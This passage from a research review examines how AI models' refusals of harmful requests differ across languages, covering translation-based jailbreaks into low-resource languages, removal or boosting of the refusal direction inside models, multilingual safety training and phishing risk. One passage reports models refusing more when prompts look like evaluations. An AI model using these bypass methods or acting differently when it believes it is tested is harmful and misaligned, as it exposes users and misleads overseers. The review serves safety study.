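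These success rates are unusually sensitive to whether the model playing the fraudster cooperates. The researchers left out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused from the first turn to play a fraudster. With the remaining models, about 28% of Chinese conversations and 21% of English ones broke down, mostly because of safety rules. With Grok-4 as the fraudster, 51% of Chinese conversations broke down, compared with 12% of English ones. Grok-4 succeeded in 3.8% of all its Chinese conversations and 8.5% of its English ones, which makes the targets look much safer in Chinese. Excluding the conversations that broke down raises those rates to about 7.7% and 9.7%, so more than half of the gap came from breakdowns.

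## How much does refusal of harmful requests vary between languages?

Grok-4's simulated scams broke down far more often in Chinese than in English, which suggests that a model's willingness to help with a scam can depend on the language. Most research on refusal has looked for the opposite gap, where models refuse most often in English. That gap was very large in 2023. It has since become small in several commercial models, but many downloadable models still refuse far less often in languages such as Telugu and Yoruba than in English.

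### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) describes results from two research teams that drew attention in 2023 to the gap in refusals between languages. One team, Yong and colleagues, translated harmful English requests into other languages and sent them to GPT-4. The requests succeeded 79% of the time for low-resource languages as a group and less than 15% for high-resource ones.

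Deng and colleagues considered both people who come across harmful answers by accident and people who seek them out. They found that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The accidental case matters most for ordinary users, who could get less safe answers just by writing in their own language.

Among the models Deng and colleagues tested, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.5% of their requests in Swahili. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are both now several generations old.

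### Commercial models since then

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) reused Deng and colleagues' requests on seven newer commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They tested English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. When they sent a single translated request, only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili).

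Every model did best in English, but the differences in harmful answers between languages were not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Language had a much clearer effect on how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

The fall from 83.5% in Swahili is too large to be chance, even though Marx and Dunaiski used only 47 requests, the ones that Google Translate had handled best. Choosing those requests probably doesn't explain the fall, because good translations should, if anything, make harmful answers more likely.

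Marx and Dunaiski also tested longer conversations, first with automatic translation and then with human testers who could correct the translation and respond to the model's output.

| Language | Harmful conversations, automatic translation | Harmful conversations, human testers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% |
| Zulu | 49.1% | 61.7% |
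| Xhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% |
| All | 59.8% | 75.8% |

English was no safer than the other languages in this test, partly because the conversations came from a collection of successful attacks in English. The models produced more irrelevant and garbled text in Zulu and Xhosa, so the low rates in those languages don't show that the models protect their speakers better.

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. The results from their human testers suggest that it matters, but the rise from 59.8% to 75.8% overstates its effect. The rate also rose by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, so the testers' freedom to adapt must have mattered too. The two columns also cover different models. The automatic figures are consistent with an average over all seven, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant, while the human testers used only GPT-4o, Gemini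 2.0 Flash and Grok. A plain average of the five human rates is 72.1%, slightly below the reported figure, probably because Swahili had only one tester and so counted for less.

Results also varied between testers working in the same language. In Zulu, one tester got harmful answers in 29% of conversations and another in 79%. That 50-point difference is larger than the difference between any two languages in the table.

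The amount of training text doesn't explain the order of the languages either. Afrikaans and Swahili each make up about 0.0095% of Common Crawl, yet results in Afrikaans, unlike those in Swahili, were much like those in English.

### Models that anyone can download

The gap is far larger in small open models. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, took 385 harmful requests in English and made a harmless version of each with the same length and structure. They then translated both versions into 17 other languages and sorted the 18 languages into four tiers by the amount of training text available:

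- **Tier 1:** English, Spanish, Chinese, German and French
- **Tier 2:** Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese
- **Tier 3:** Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili
- **Tier 4:** Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese

With plain translation, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse about 8% of harmful requests in tier 1 languages and over 70% in tiers 3 and 4. The figure was 100% in Yoruba and 98% in Scottish Gaelic. In tier 4, the average share not refused was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5 7B and about 35% for Aya Expanse 8B, which Cohere built for multilingual use.

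The tiers are only a rough guide to refusal rates. Llama failed to refuse 15% of the requests in Hindi, while Qwen failed to refuse 96% and Aya 95% in Swahili, which is in the same tier.

Ifebi and colleagues measured how far harmful requests and the matched harmless ones moved each model's internal activations along its refusal direction, which separates requests the model refuses from requests it answers. In tier 3 languages, the activations usually still differed between harmful and harmless requests, but harmful requests often didn't move them far enough in that direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, even this difference had almost disappeared by the later stages of processing.

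In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested commercial and open models with 200 harmful requests in each of ten languages. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for six of those languages.

| Model | English | Arabic | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 5.5% | 6.0% | 8.0% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
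| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 1.5% | 6.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 39.5% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 15.5% | 26.5% | 44.5% | 17.0% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% | 13.5% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 33.0% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 19.0% | 46.5% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 gave unsafe answers to at most 8% of requests in every language, and Claude did no better in English than in Swahili. For these two models, the languages differed by only a handful of requests, which is too few to rank them reliably. The open models gave several times as many unsafe answers in Telugu as in English. A larger model didn't reliably close this gap, since Llama 3.1 70B was as unsafe in Telugu as the 8B version.

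### When models refuse more outside English

An open model can refuse harmful requests more often in another language than in English. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. Under the condition labelled as ordinary deployment, Gemma 3 27B refused 71.9% of the requests in English and 93.0% in Kannada, while Qwen3 32B refused 80.9% in English and 63.8% in Kannada. Averaging the two models would nearly cancel these differences because they go in opposite directions.

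*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examines how models with access to a tool handle harmful requests in seven languages. When Gemma 4 31B answered without using the tool, between 1.7% and 24.5% of its answers were harmful, depending on the language, with the highest rate in Igbo. Qwen 3.5 27B gave no harmful answers without using the tool in any of the seven languages.

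A model that refuses more often may also refuse harmless requests. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that some refused too many harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others failed to flag unsafe answers.

In the study, safety judgments of the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. A strict definition of agreement could produce such a low figure even if behaviour were fairly consistent. Suppose agreement requires the same judgment in all 12 languages, and the usual judgment occurs 84% of the time in each language, independently of the others. All 12 would then match about 12% of the time (0.84¹²).

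### Which languages developers test

AI companies publish safety results in documents called system cards or model cards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives separate results for seven languages.

| Language | Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.89% | 0.37% |
| Russian | 0.39% | 0.35% |
| Chinese | 0.36% | 0.56% |
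| French | 0.28% | 0.54% |
| Korean | 0.28% | 0.82% |
| Hindi | 0.22% | 1.06% |
| Arabic | 0.13% | 1.09% |

The model gave harmful answers most often in English, about seven times as often as in Arabic. It also refused harmless requests about three times as often in Arabic and Hindi as in English, so it seems slightly more cautious in those languages. All these rates are very low. Anthropic describes the test as nearly saturated, meaning it is too easy to reveal much about new models, but ran the harder version only in English.

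Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, covers the same seven languages but combines them into one rate. Through the programming interface, without added instructions, 96.34% of answers were harmless. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, this rate could mean that every language had a failure rate of 3.66%, or that one had a rate of about 26% and the others had no failures. Nothing in the card suggests that the failures were concentrated in one language, and Anthropic links them mainly to topics such as illegal substances and disordered eating, but the combined rate isn't enough to rule it out.

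Average scores have hidden failures in individual languages before. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, re-examined another team's scores for four older models in up to ten languages. Vicuna's answers were harmless 69.3% of the time on average, but only 18.4% of the time in Bengali. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2, but its lowest score in any language was below PaLM-2's lowest. Yong and colleagues recommend that developers report the score for the worst language as well as the average.

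xAI uses six languages. For xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), the company translated harmful requests across English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. xAI's *Grok 4.1 model card* (2025) gives one combined rate for all six, with the model answering 7% of harmful requests when it reasoned first and 5% when it didn't. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes a test in the same six languages.

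Together, these tests cover nine languages but leave out Bengali, Telugu, Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, in which researchers found some of the largest gaps in open models. Coverage can also change between releases. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, reports refusal tests in English only.

Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed published reports on 24 highly ranked chatbot models. Of these models, 20 supported many languages, but only 5 of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one language.

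### Which languages researchers study

Academic research has the same bias toward English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics between 2020 and 2024, then excluded the 28% that weren't about language model safety. In 2024, 118 papers studied only English, while 35 covered at least one other language. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. Afrikaans appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

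About half of the English-only papers (50.6%) never named the language they studied. Readers have to work it out from the datasets, and could easily mistake results for English for findings about language models in general.

The share of papers that were English-only stayed between 73% and 86% each year, with no clear trend. The survey describes the language gap as growing, and the difference in the number of papers did grow, from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024, but the field grew just as quickly.

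Lemofouet and colleagues searched more widely for work on low-resource languages and kept 50 of about 1,500 papers. They report that African languages have fewer safety benchmarks than the languages of other multilingual regions, and that earlier reviews tended to group them with other low-resource languages. This grouping hides differences like the one between Afrikaans and Swahili.

### How a test can create or hide a gap

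Ifebi and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5 7B failed to refuse 96% of harmful requests in Swahili. Atil and colleagues tested the same model in Swahili, using requests translated from the same English collection, and counted only 36% of its answers as unsafe.

Much of this difference probably comes from scoring. Ifebi and colleagues count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. They first remove incoherent answers, but they check only language, characters and length, so a fluent answer based on a misreading of the request would still count. Atil and colleagues let their judge label an answer invalid, and report only the answers it labelled unsafe. The two teams may also have used different translations.

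The choice of measure can determine whether a gap appears between languages. For example, suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and 100 in a language it handles badly.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 40 |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 10 |
| Unusable answers | 0 | 50 |
| Harmful answers as a share of all answers | 10% | 10% |
| Everything except refusals | 10% | 60% |
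| Harmful answers as a share of refusals and harmful answers | 10% | 20% |

The first percentage shows no gap, the second a very large one, and the third a moderate one. The first is the best measure of how much harmful text the model produces today, but it is a poor predictor of future harm because unusable answers protect people only until the model learns the language better.

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, only 2.0% of the answers that ten models gave without using the tool were harmful. Among the smaller models, however, refusals made up only 65.5% of such answers in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole. These models were also the worst at recognising the purpose of a request, so their low rate of harmful answers partly reflects a failure to understand the requests.

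*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) argues that tests using free-form answers confuse safety with poor grammar. It instead measures to which of several prepared answers a model assigns the highest probability, which separates the model's preferences from its writing ability. But this method can't show what someone asking for a phishing email would get, because the model would have to write the email.

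A clumsy translation may make a harmful request sound innocent, or turn it into nonsense that the model can't act on. Marx and Dunaiski checked for this by translating each request back into English and comparing it with the original. They kept only the requests with the best scores, which left 55 of the 537 longer conversations. This removes many bad translations, but the remaining requests may not be typical, because requests that translate well may be simpler.

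The judge can also make mistakes. Ifebi and colleagues translated answers back into English because their judge model is less reliable in other languages. Atil and colleagues found in early experiments that their judge, GPT-4o, was more accurate when it read the original answers. They asked native speakers to label 100 answers per language and reported good agreement for nine languages, but they had no Swahili speaker, so their Swahili rates have the least support.

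Models may also behave better when a prompt looks like a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Qwen3 32B's refusal rate was 17 percentage points lower in Kannada than in English when prompts were labeled as deployment. The gap shrank to less than 3 points when prompts were explicitly labeled as an evaluation. For Qwen2.5 72B, the refusal rate in Kannada went from 10 points below English to 4 points above it. A developer whose prompts look like a test could therefore miss a gap that users encounter.

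### Requests for fraud and phishing

None of these studies reports how often models agree to ordinary phishing requests in each language. Atil and colleagues divide their main test into categories such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment, with no separate category for fraud. The models usually refused harassment requests but refused cybercrime and misinformation requests much less often. Because refusal varies so much by subject, the overall difference between languages is only indirect evidence about phishing.

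Refusal rates could vary less between languages for phishing than for harmful requests in general. Phi-3 complied with most of Mishra and colleagues' phishing requests, so its refusal rate can't fall much further in another language. The rate could fall more for a model that reliably refuses phishing requests in English.

It could also be larger, because phishing depends on local institutions. A model may recognise a fake message from the American tax authority but not one from a Nigerian bank. Translating English test requests into Hausa or Yoruba wouldn't reveal this, since the translations would still mention American institutions. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a similar failure outside fraud, in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe.

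*IndicSafeEval* (2026) scores fraud separately in several Indian languages, but it uses requests designed to overcome refusals, so its rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

*Inspect India Evals* (2026), from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, comes closest to a test of local fraud. One part contains harmful requests in English, Hindi, Tamil, Telugu and Bengali, including some for investment scams and fake payment demands. Another covers public digital services such as UPI, India's instant payment system, and Aadhaar, its biometric identity scheme. This part has both honest questions and harmful requests, such as one for a phishing message that imitates a UPI fraud alert.

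All five models in the ministry's trial run refused every harmful request in the multilingual part. But each model received only five requests, so its true refusal rate could be as low as 48%. The results also don't give separate rates for languages or for fraud.

The scoring may be unreliable too. A keyword search classified the clear cases, and Llama 3.1 8B classified the rest. When the ministry tested that model on multiple-choice knowledge questions in English and 15 other languages used in India, the model answered 26.2% correctly, about the same as guessing among four options.

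Scores on public digital services varied more. Gemma 2 27B and Sarvam-M, a model from an Indian company, handled all five requests correctly, while DeepSeek-R1 14B handled one. The score counts both refusing harmful requests and answering honest ones, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek-R1 helped with fraud or turned honest users away. The ministry recommends at least 50 requests per task in future tests. If a model refused all 50, its true refusal rate would probably be at least 93%.

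## Why does safety training carry over to some languages and not others?

Developers do most of their safety training in English and rely on it to carry over to other languages. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites research in which training on human feedback cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but by only 20% in low-resource ones. The amount of text in a language predicts refusal only roughly, so researchers have looked inside models to find where refusal fails.

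### What has to happen for a model to refuse

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to understand it, represent it internally as harmful, and connect that representation to refusing. If any of these steps fails, the model may answer.

Sometimes a model doesn't understand the language at all. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to read models' answers in four African languages. Qwen2.5 often corrupted the Amharic script, and AfriqueQwen inserted Bible verses into answers in Twi, a language of Ghana. Answers like these do no harm, but they score low on safety under the rules in *AfriGuard* (2026) because the model hasn't recognised any risk.

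In other cases the model understands the request and helps anyway. Mistral, for example, answered one harmful request in fluent, grammatical Swahili. It may not have detected the harm, or it may have detected it but still not refused. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) found that detecting harm and refusing are separate processes in nine models from six developers. After harmful content is detected, one small component activates others that push the model toward refusing.

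### The refusal direction

As a model processes a request, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them layer by layer. To find the refusal direction, researchers record the activations at one layer for many harmful and many harmless requests, average each group and subtract:

r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Here μ is the average list of numbers for a group, and r is the refusal direction. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 3.

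| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 2) | (5, 2) | (4, 0) |
| Language A | (1, 6) | (2, 6) | (1, 0) |
| Language B | (1, 9) | (1, 13) | (0, 4) |

In language A, harmful requests shift the activations in the same direction as in English but only a quarter as far, so the model usually answers them. In language B, they shift the activations as far as in English but in a different direction. The model still separates harmful from harmless requests well, but it never refuses.

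Cosine similarity compares only the directions. It is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles, so language A scores 1 and language B scores 0. Oppong and colleagues also measure how much of the English signal survives:

retained signal = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the lists and adding the results. Language A retains (4 × 1 + 0 × 0) / (4 × 4 + 0 × 0) = 25% of the English signal, and language B retains none.

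Neither measure shows whether the direction causes refusals, so researchers test this by removing it from a model's activations, or adding more of it, and counting how many harmful requests the model then answers.

### Do all languages share one direction?

For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages. Removing the refusal direction found in English made models answer far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions found in German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well. Models then answered around 90% or more of the harmful requests in other safety-aligned languages (those in which they normally refuse).

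Yoruba was the exception. Llama 3.1 8B already answered 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced the share of harmful requests it answered to zero in most languages, but only from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

Wang and colleagues attribute such failures to poor separation, meaning that the direction is the same as in English but harmful and harmless requests lie too close together along it, as in language A. In support of this, the activations of harmful requests that Llama answered lay between those of harmless requests and those of refused ones. When the researchers moved these activations toward those of the refused requests, the models refused nearly all of the requests they had answered.

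Their measure of separation, the silhouette score, fits the refusal rates less well. The score is near 1 for two distinct clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. For Llama, it was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. Separation was better in Yoruba than in German, yet Llama rarely refused harmful requests in Yoruba and answered only 3.5% of them in German. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same mismatch. Something other than separation, at least as this score measures it, must explain the low refusal rates in Yoruba.

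Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) therefore repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on one model, Qwen2.5 14B. On Joshi and colleagues' scale, Belarusian is in class 3 and the other two are in class 1. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered after Ivanova removed a direction computed from each language.

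| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The English and Belarusian directions clearly control refusal in English and Belarusian. The last two columns are harder to read, because a model that already answers 92% of requests can't answer many more. Ivanova corrects for this by calculating how much of the remaining room each removal used up:

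effect = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

For the English direction in Tajik, this is (0.991 − 0.920) / (1 − 0.920), or about 0.89, so the English direction works there too. The Bashkir direction has an effect of only 0.01 in English.

Ivanova describes universality as a matter of degree: the more reliably a model refuses in a language, the more useful the direction computed from that language. The results fit this description better than Ivanova's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik fail to control refusal reliably in any language. That conclusion is too strong for Tajik, because removing the Tajik direction nearly tripled the share of Belarusian requests that the model answered, an effect of 0.63.

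In this model, separation and refusal do fall together. The silhouette score, which measures separation, drops from 0.36 in English to 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.09 in Yoruba, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. This pattern supports Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own scores do. But Ivanova measured every language at layer 30, while the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at layers 35 to 40 and the Tajik signal did so at layers 20 to 25. Measuring at a single layer can therefore make a signal look weaker than it is. The Bashkir results also depend on machine translations that Ivanova could check only through knowledge of Russian and Turkish.

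### Does the model recognise harm without refusing?

Oppong and colleagues had native speakers correct machine translations of harmful English requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then write a second version of each to suit the local culture. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the translated requests retained less than 10% of the English refusal signal in 11 of 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, which retained 27%. In six combinations the figure was negative, meaning that harmful requests moved the activations slightly away from refusal.

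The translated and localised versions of a request produced very similar activations, with cosine similarities between 0.95 and 0.996. Oppong and colleagues take this to mean that models encode the harmful concepts but that these don't trigger a refusal, as in language B.

The low retained signal is convincing, but this explanation is weak because a model should represent two versions of the same request similarly whether or not it detects the harm. For example, a request to forge a document and its localised version could match simply because both are about documents.

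A better test of recognition is whether a classifier trained on English activations can identify harmful requests in the other languages. The classifier often gave Hausa and Twi requests a low probability of being harmful, which points to a failure of recognition. In Swahili, it classified Mistral's activations as harmful even though they didn't line up with the English refusal direction. We would expect this result if Mistral detected the harm but didn't link it to refusal, and it fits Mistral's fluent but harmful answer in Swahili.

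The retained signal also predicts behaviour poorly. Hausa had the weakest signal overall, yet the models gave standard refusal phrases a probability of 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in the other three languages. These probabilities don't include refusals that are worded unusually or written in the wrong language. Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational and note that developers hadn't specifically trained models of this size to refuse in African languages.

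The evidence for a missing link is stronger in Indian languages. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major languages of India, and compared how harmful requests shift its activations in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Halfway through the network, the cosine similarity between English and the Indian languages was about 0.90, so the model represents harm in nearly the same way in all six.

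The change that produces the refusal comes later and is almost at right angles to this harm signal. Sarvam-30B sends each piece of text through a few of its 128 specialised subnetworks. Midway through the model, harmful requests in English and the Indian languages went through many of the same subnetworks, but by the last layer they shared almost none. Kompella and Mahajan suggest this is why the model can detect that a request in one language is harmful and still fail to refuse it.

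The researchers conclude that the gap isn't a failure to detect harm, but some of their results also fit a weak harm signal. The signal in English was about one and a half times as strong as in any Indian language. When the researchers boosted it throughout the model's answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of harmless ones. Since the boost wouldn't work without a link between harm and refusal, that link seems to exist in these languages, but the normal signal is often too weak to trigger it.

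### Where the studies disagree

The findings appear to conflict largely because the studies test different things. Wang and colleagues claim universality only for languages in which models already refuse, and none of Oppong and colleagues' four languages clearly qualifies. Removing the English direction shows that refusals depend on it when they happen, whereas the retained signal measures how far harmful requests push a model along it. In language A, refusals would depend entirely on the English direction but would be rare.

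The studies also chose their examples differently. Before computing a direction, Wang and colleagues discarded harmful requests that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so in languages with few refusals they average mostly over requests the model would answer. Wang and colleagues' method should make languages look more alike than Oppong and colleagues' method, even in the same model.

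Wang and colleagues report that the Yoruba direction runs roughly parallel to the English one, but Ivanova found that the two diverge substantially. The models could account for the difference, since Ivanova used a larger Qwen2.5 model than the one whose directions Wang and colleagues plotted. Running both analyses on the same models, at every layer and with the same filter, would settle the disagreement.

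The studies also disagree about why safety training fails to carry over, and the cause may differ between languages. In Hindi and Belarusian, the most likely cause is a weak signal, because the direction closely resembles the English one and adding more of it reduces harmful answers. Adding the English direction cut the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. In Bashkir and Tajik, poor understanding of the request, poor recognition of harm and a weak link between recognition and refusal could all contribute.

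### Training models to refuse in more languages

If the signal is only weak, developers could strengthen it while the model runs. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* proposes using the English direction to do this in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa, which would avoid collecting training examples in each language. The more common remedy is to train the model on refusals in many languages.

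Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a large multilingual safety training set from 2,000 harmful English requests. They turned each request into a template by replacing its harmful words with labelled blanks, then translated the template into 43 other languages. Filling the blanks in different ways produced harmful requests, versions with local names and institutions, and harmless requests with almost the same wording. The harmless requests are meant to teach the model not to refuse everything that sounds suspicious.

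Training had two stages, first on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. The tests used requests from a separate collection and included 16 languages that weren't in the training set. Attack success here means the share of harmful requests that got an answer another model judged unsafe.

| Model | Attack success, trained languages | Attack success, new languages | Harmless requests refused, outside English | School maths problems solved |
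|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 51.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 76.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 68.5% |

The models became much safer in the new languages too, so they didn't just memorise refusals language by language. Some of the new languages were easy tests, though. Bosnian, for example, is very close to Croatian and Serbian, which were both in the training set. Hausa is a harder test. Attack success for Apertus in Hausa fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%, still three times the average for new languages. In Belarusian it fell from 13.5% to 1.9%.

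Training on a language didn't guarantee an improvement either. Olmo's attack success rate in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1% even though Amharic was in the training set, an increase that isn't visible in Neuwinger and colleagues' averages. One possible reason is that Olmo wrote such poor Amharic before training that few of its answers were usable, and the training made it better at answering as well as at refusing.

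Training's effect on over-refusal depends heavily on the model. Apertus refused fewer harmless requests after training than before, while Olmo refused about seven times as many. The true increase for Olmo may be smaller, because safety experts who checked a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels but 91% of the "harmful" ones. All three models also got noticeably worse at maths.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested more directly whether English training is enough. Their dataset, RefusEU, pairs harmful requests in 12 European languages with a refusal and an unsafe answer, and training teaches the model to prefer the refusal. They used different mixtures of languages to retrain two Llama models from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. The table shows the average attack success in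 Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None (refusal removed) | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| English only | 3.3% | 9.1% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All languages except English | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| Original model, for comparison | 18.5% | 4.4% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety training in English alone is insufficient. The results for the larger model support this, since attacks in Slovenian succeeded 19.8% of the time after English-only training. But the results for the smaller model don't, because it did better when trained in English alone than in all 12 languages.

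The model trained on the full mixture may have benefited from more examples rather than more languages, since that mixture had 34,668 examples and the English one had 2,889. The models had also learned to refuse before other developers removed that behaviour. Training in English may have partly restored old refusals in Slovenian or Latvian, which would be easier than teaching them for the first time. These languages also have far more text available than Hausa or Twi. Polish is in class 4 on Joshi and colleagues' scale of language resources, just below English.

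Neuwinger and colleagues used another collection of harmful requests to test a Llama 8B model trained on RefusEU. The attack success rate averaged 0.0% across nine languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which RefusEU doesn't cover. The average was 3.3% for the original Llama and 0.9% for the version trained on templates. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, because the collection contains no harmless requests. Over-refusal is a serious possibility because the preferred answer in RefusEU is always a refusal.

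### Would the same mechanism stop a scam?

The experiments in this section use openly harmful requests, such as one for a defamatory article. None of them tests whether the results also hold for phishing or false charity appeals.

The inference is most plausible when the user admits the fraud. A request to impersonate a bank and steal passwords is openly harmful, so it may move a model along the same direction as other harmful requests. If so, refusals should weaken in the same languages as they do for those requests, and multilingual safety training should help.

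Even then, phishing may have its own direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found that 11 categories of refusal and other non-compliance correspond to different directions, and some of these may carry over between languages better than others. Phishing may also be only weakly linked to refusal in English, since Phi-3 recognised almost every phishing request in Mishra and colleagues' test but wrote most of the messages anyway. If English training never established that link, it can't carry over to Hausa. However, Phi-3 labelled the requests in answer to a direct question, which doesn't prove that it detected the harm while writing the messages.

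The refusal direction can't separate a thief's request from an honest fundraiser's when the two are identical. Identical text produces identical activations, so the difference between the two averages is zero in every language. Many real requests don't openly admit fraud but contain small clues, such as an unfamiliar web address or a demand for secrecy. A model has to recognize those clues before it can treat the request as harmful, so weak language skills are a bigger problem here than with a blunt request.

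Local details can also affect which harmful requests succeed. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, requests with local names and institutions succeeded about as often as generic versions that were otherwise worded the same, but only 40% to 45% of the harmful behaviours that succeeded in either version succeeded in both. Phishing that imitates local banks could show the same pattern.

The connection is even weaker for an AI agent that receives a scam, because its user hasn't made a harmful request. Declining to pay a fake charity might depend on checking evidence rather than on this direction.

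Researchers could test the inference by giving a model matched requests in English and Hausa for phishing messages and false charity appeals, along with honest requests that differ only in stated purpose. They would compute the refusal direction from other, openly harmful requests, then strengthen it. If the model refused more of the fraudulent requests but no more of the honest ones, the same mechanism would probably be at work. If refusals of both rose equally, strengthening the direction would only be making the model more cautious.

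## Do persuasion, phishing and phishing detection work equally well in every language?

A model that readily writes phishing messages in Hausa does damage only if Hausa speakers believe them. Whether they do depends on how well the model writes Hausa and on what might warn the reader, such as clumsy wording or an alert on their phone. These factors vary between languages, in ways that can raise or lower the risk.

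### Clumsy wording as a warning

A model's bad writing can protect speakers of a language, because few people would trust a bank message written in text like Qwen2.5's corrupted Amharic. Until recently, models had trouble even with Spanish. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) cites a 2024 vocabulary test in which two-thirds of the models couldn't define more than half of the Spanish words. One of them, Llama 2 7B, defined 42 of 100 words correctly but used only 3 of 100 correctly in context.

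The opposing argument is that language models help scammers most in languages they couldn't already write well. Before these models, a gang that didn't speak Finnish had to hire someone who did or send a bad translation, and Finns could often spot the scam by its mistakes. A model that writes passable Finnish removes that warning. English speakers lose less of this protection, because many scammers could presumably write good English already.

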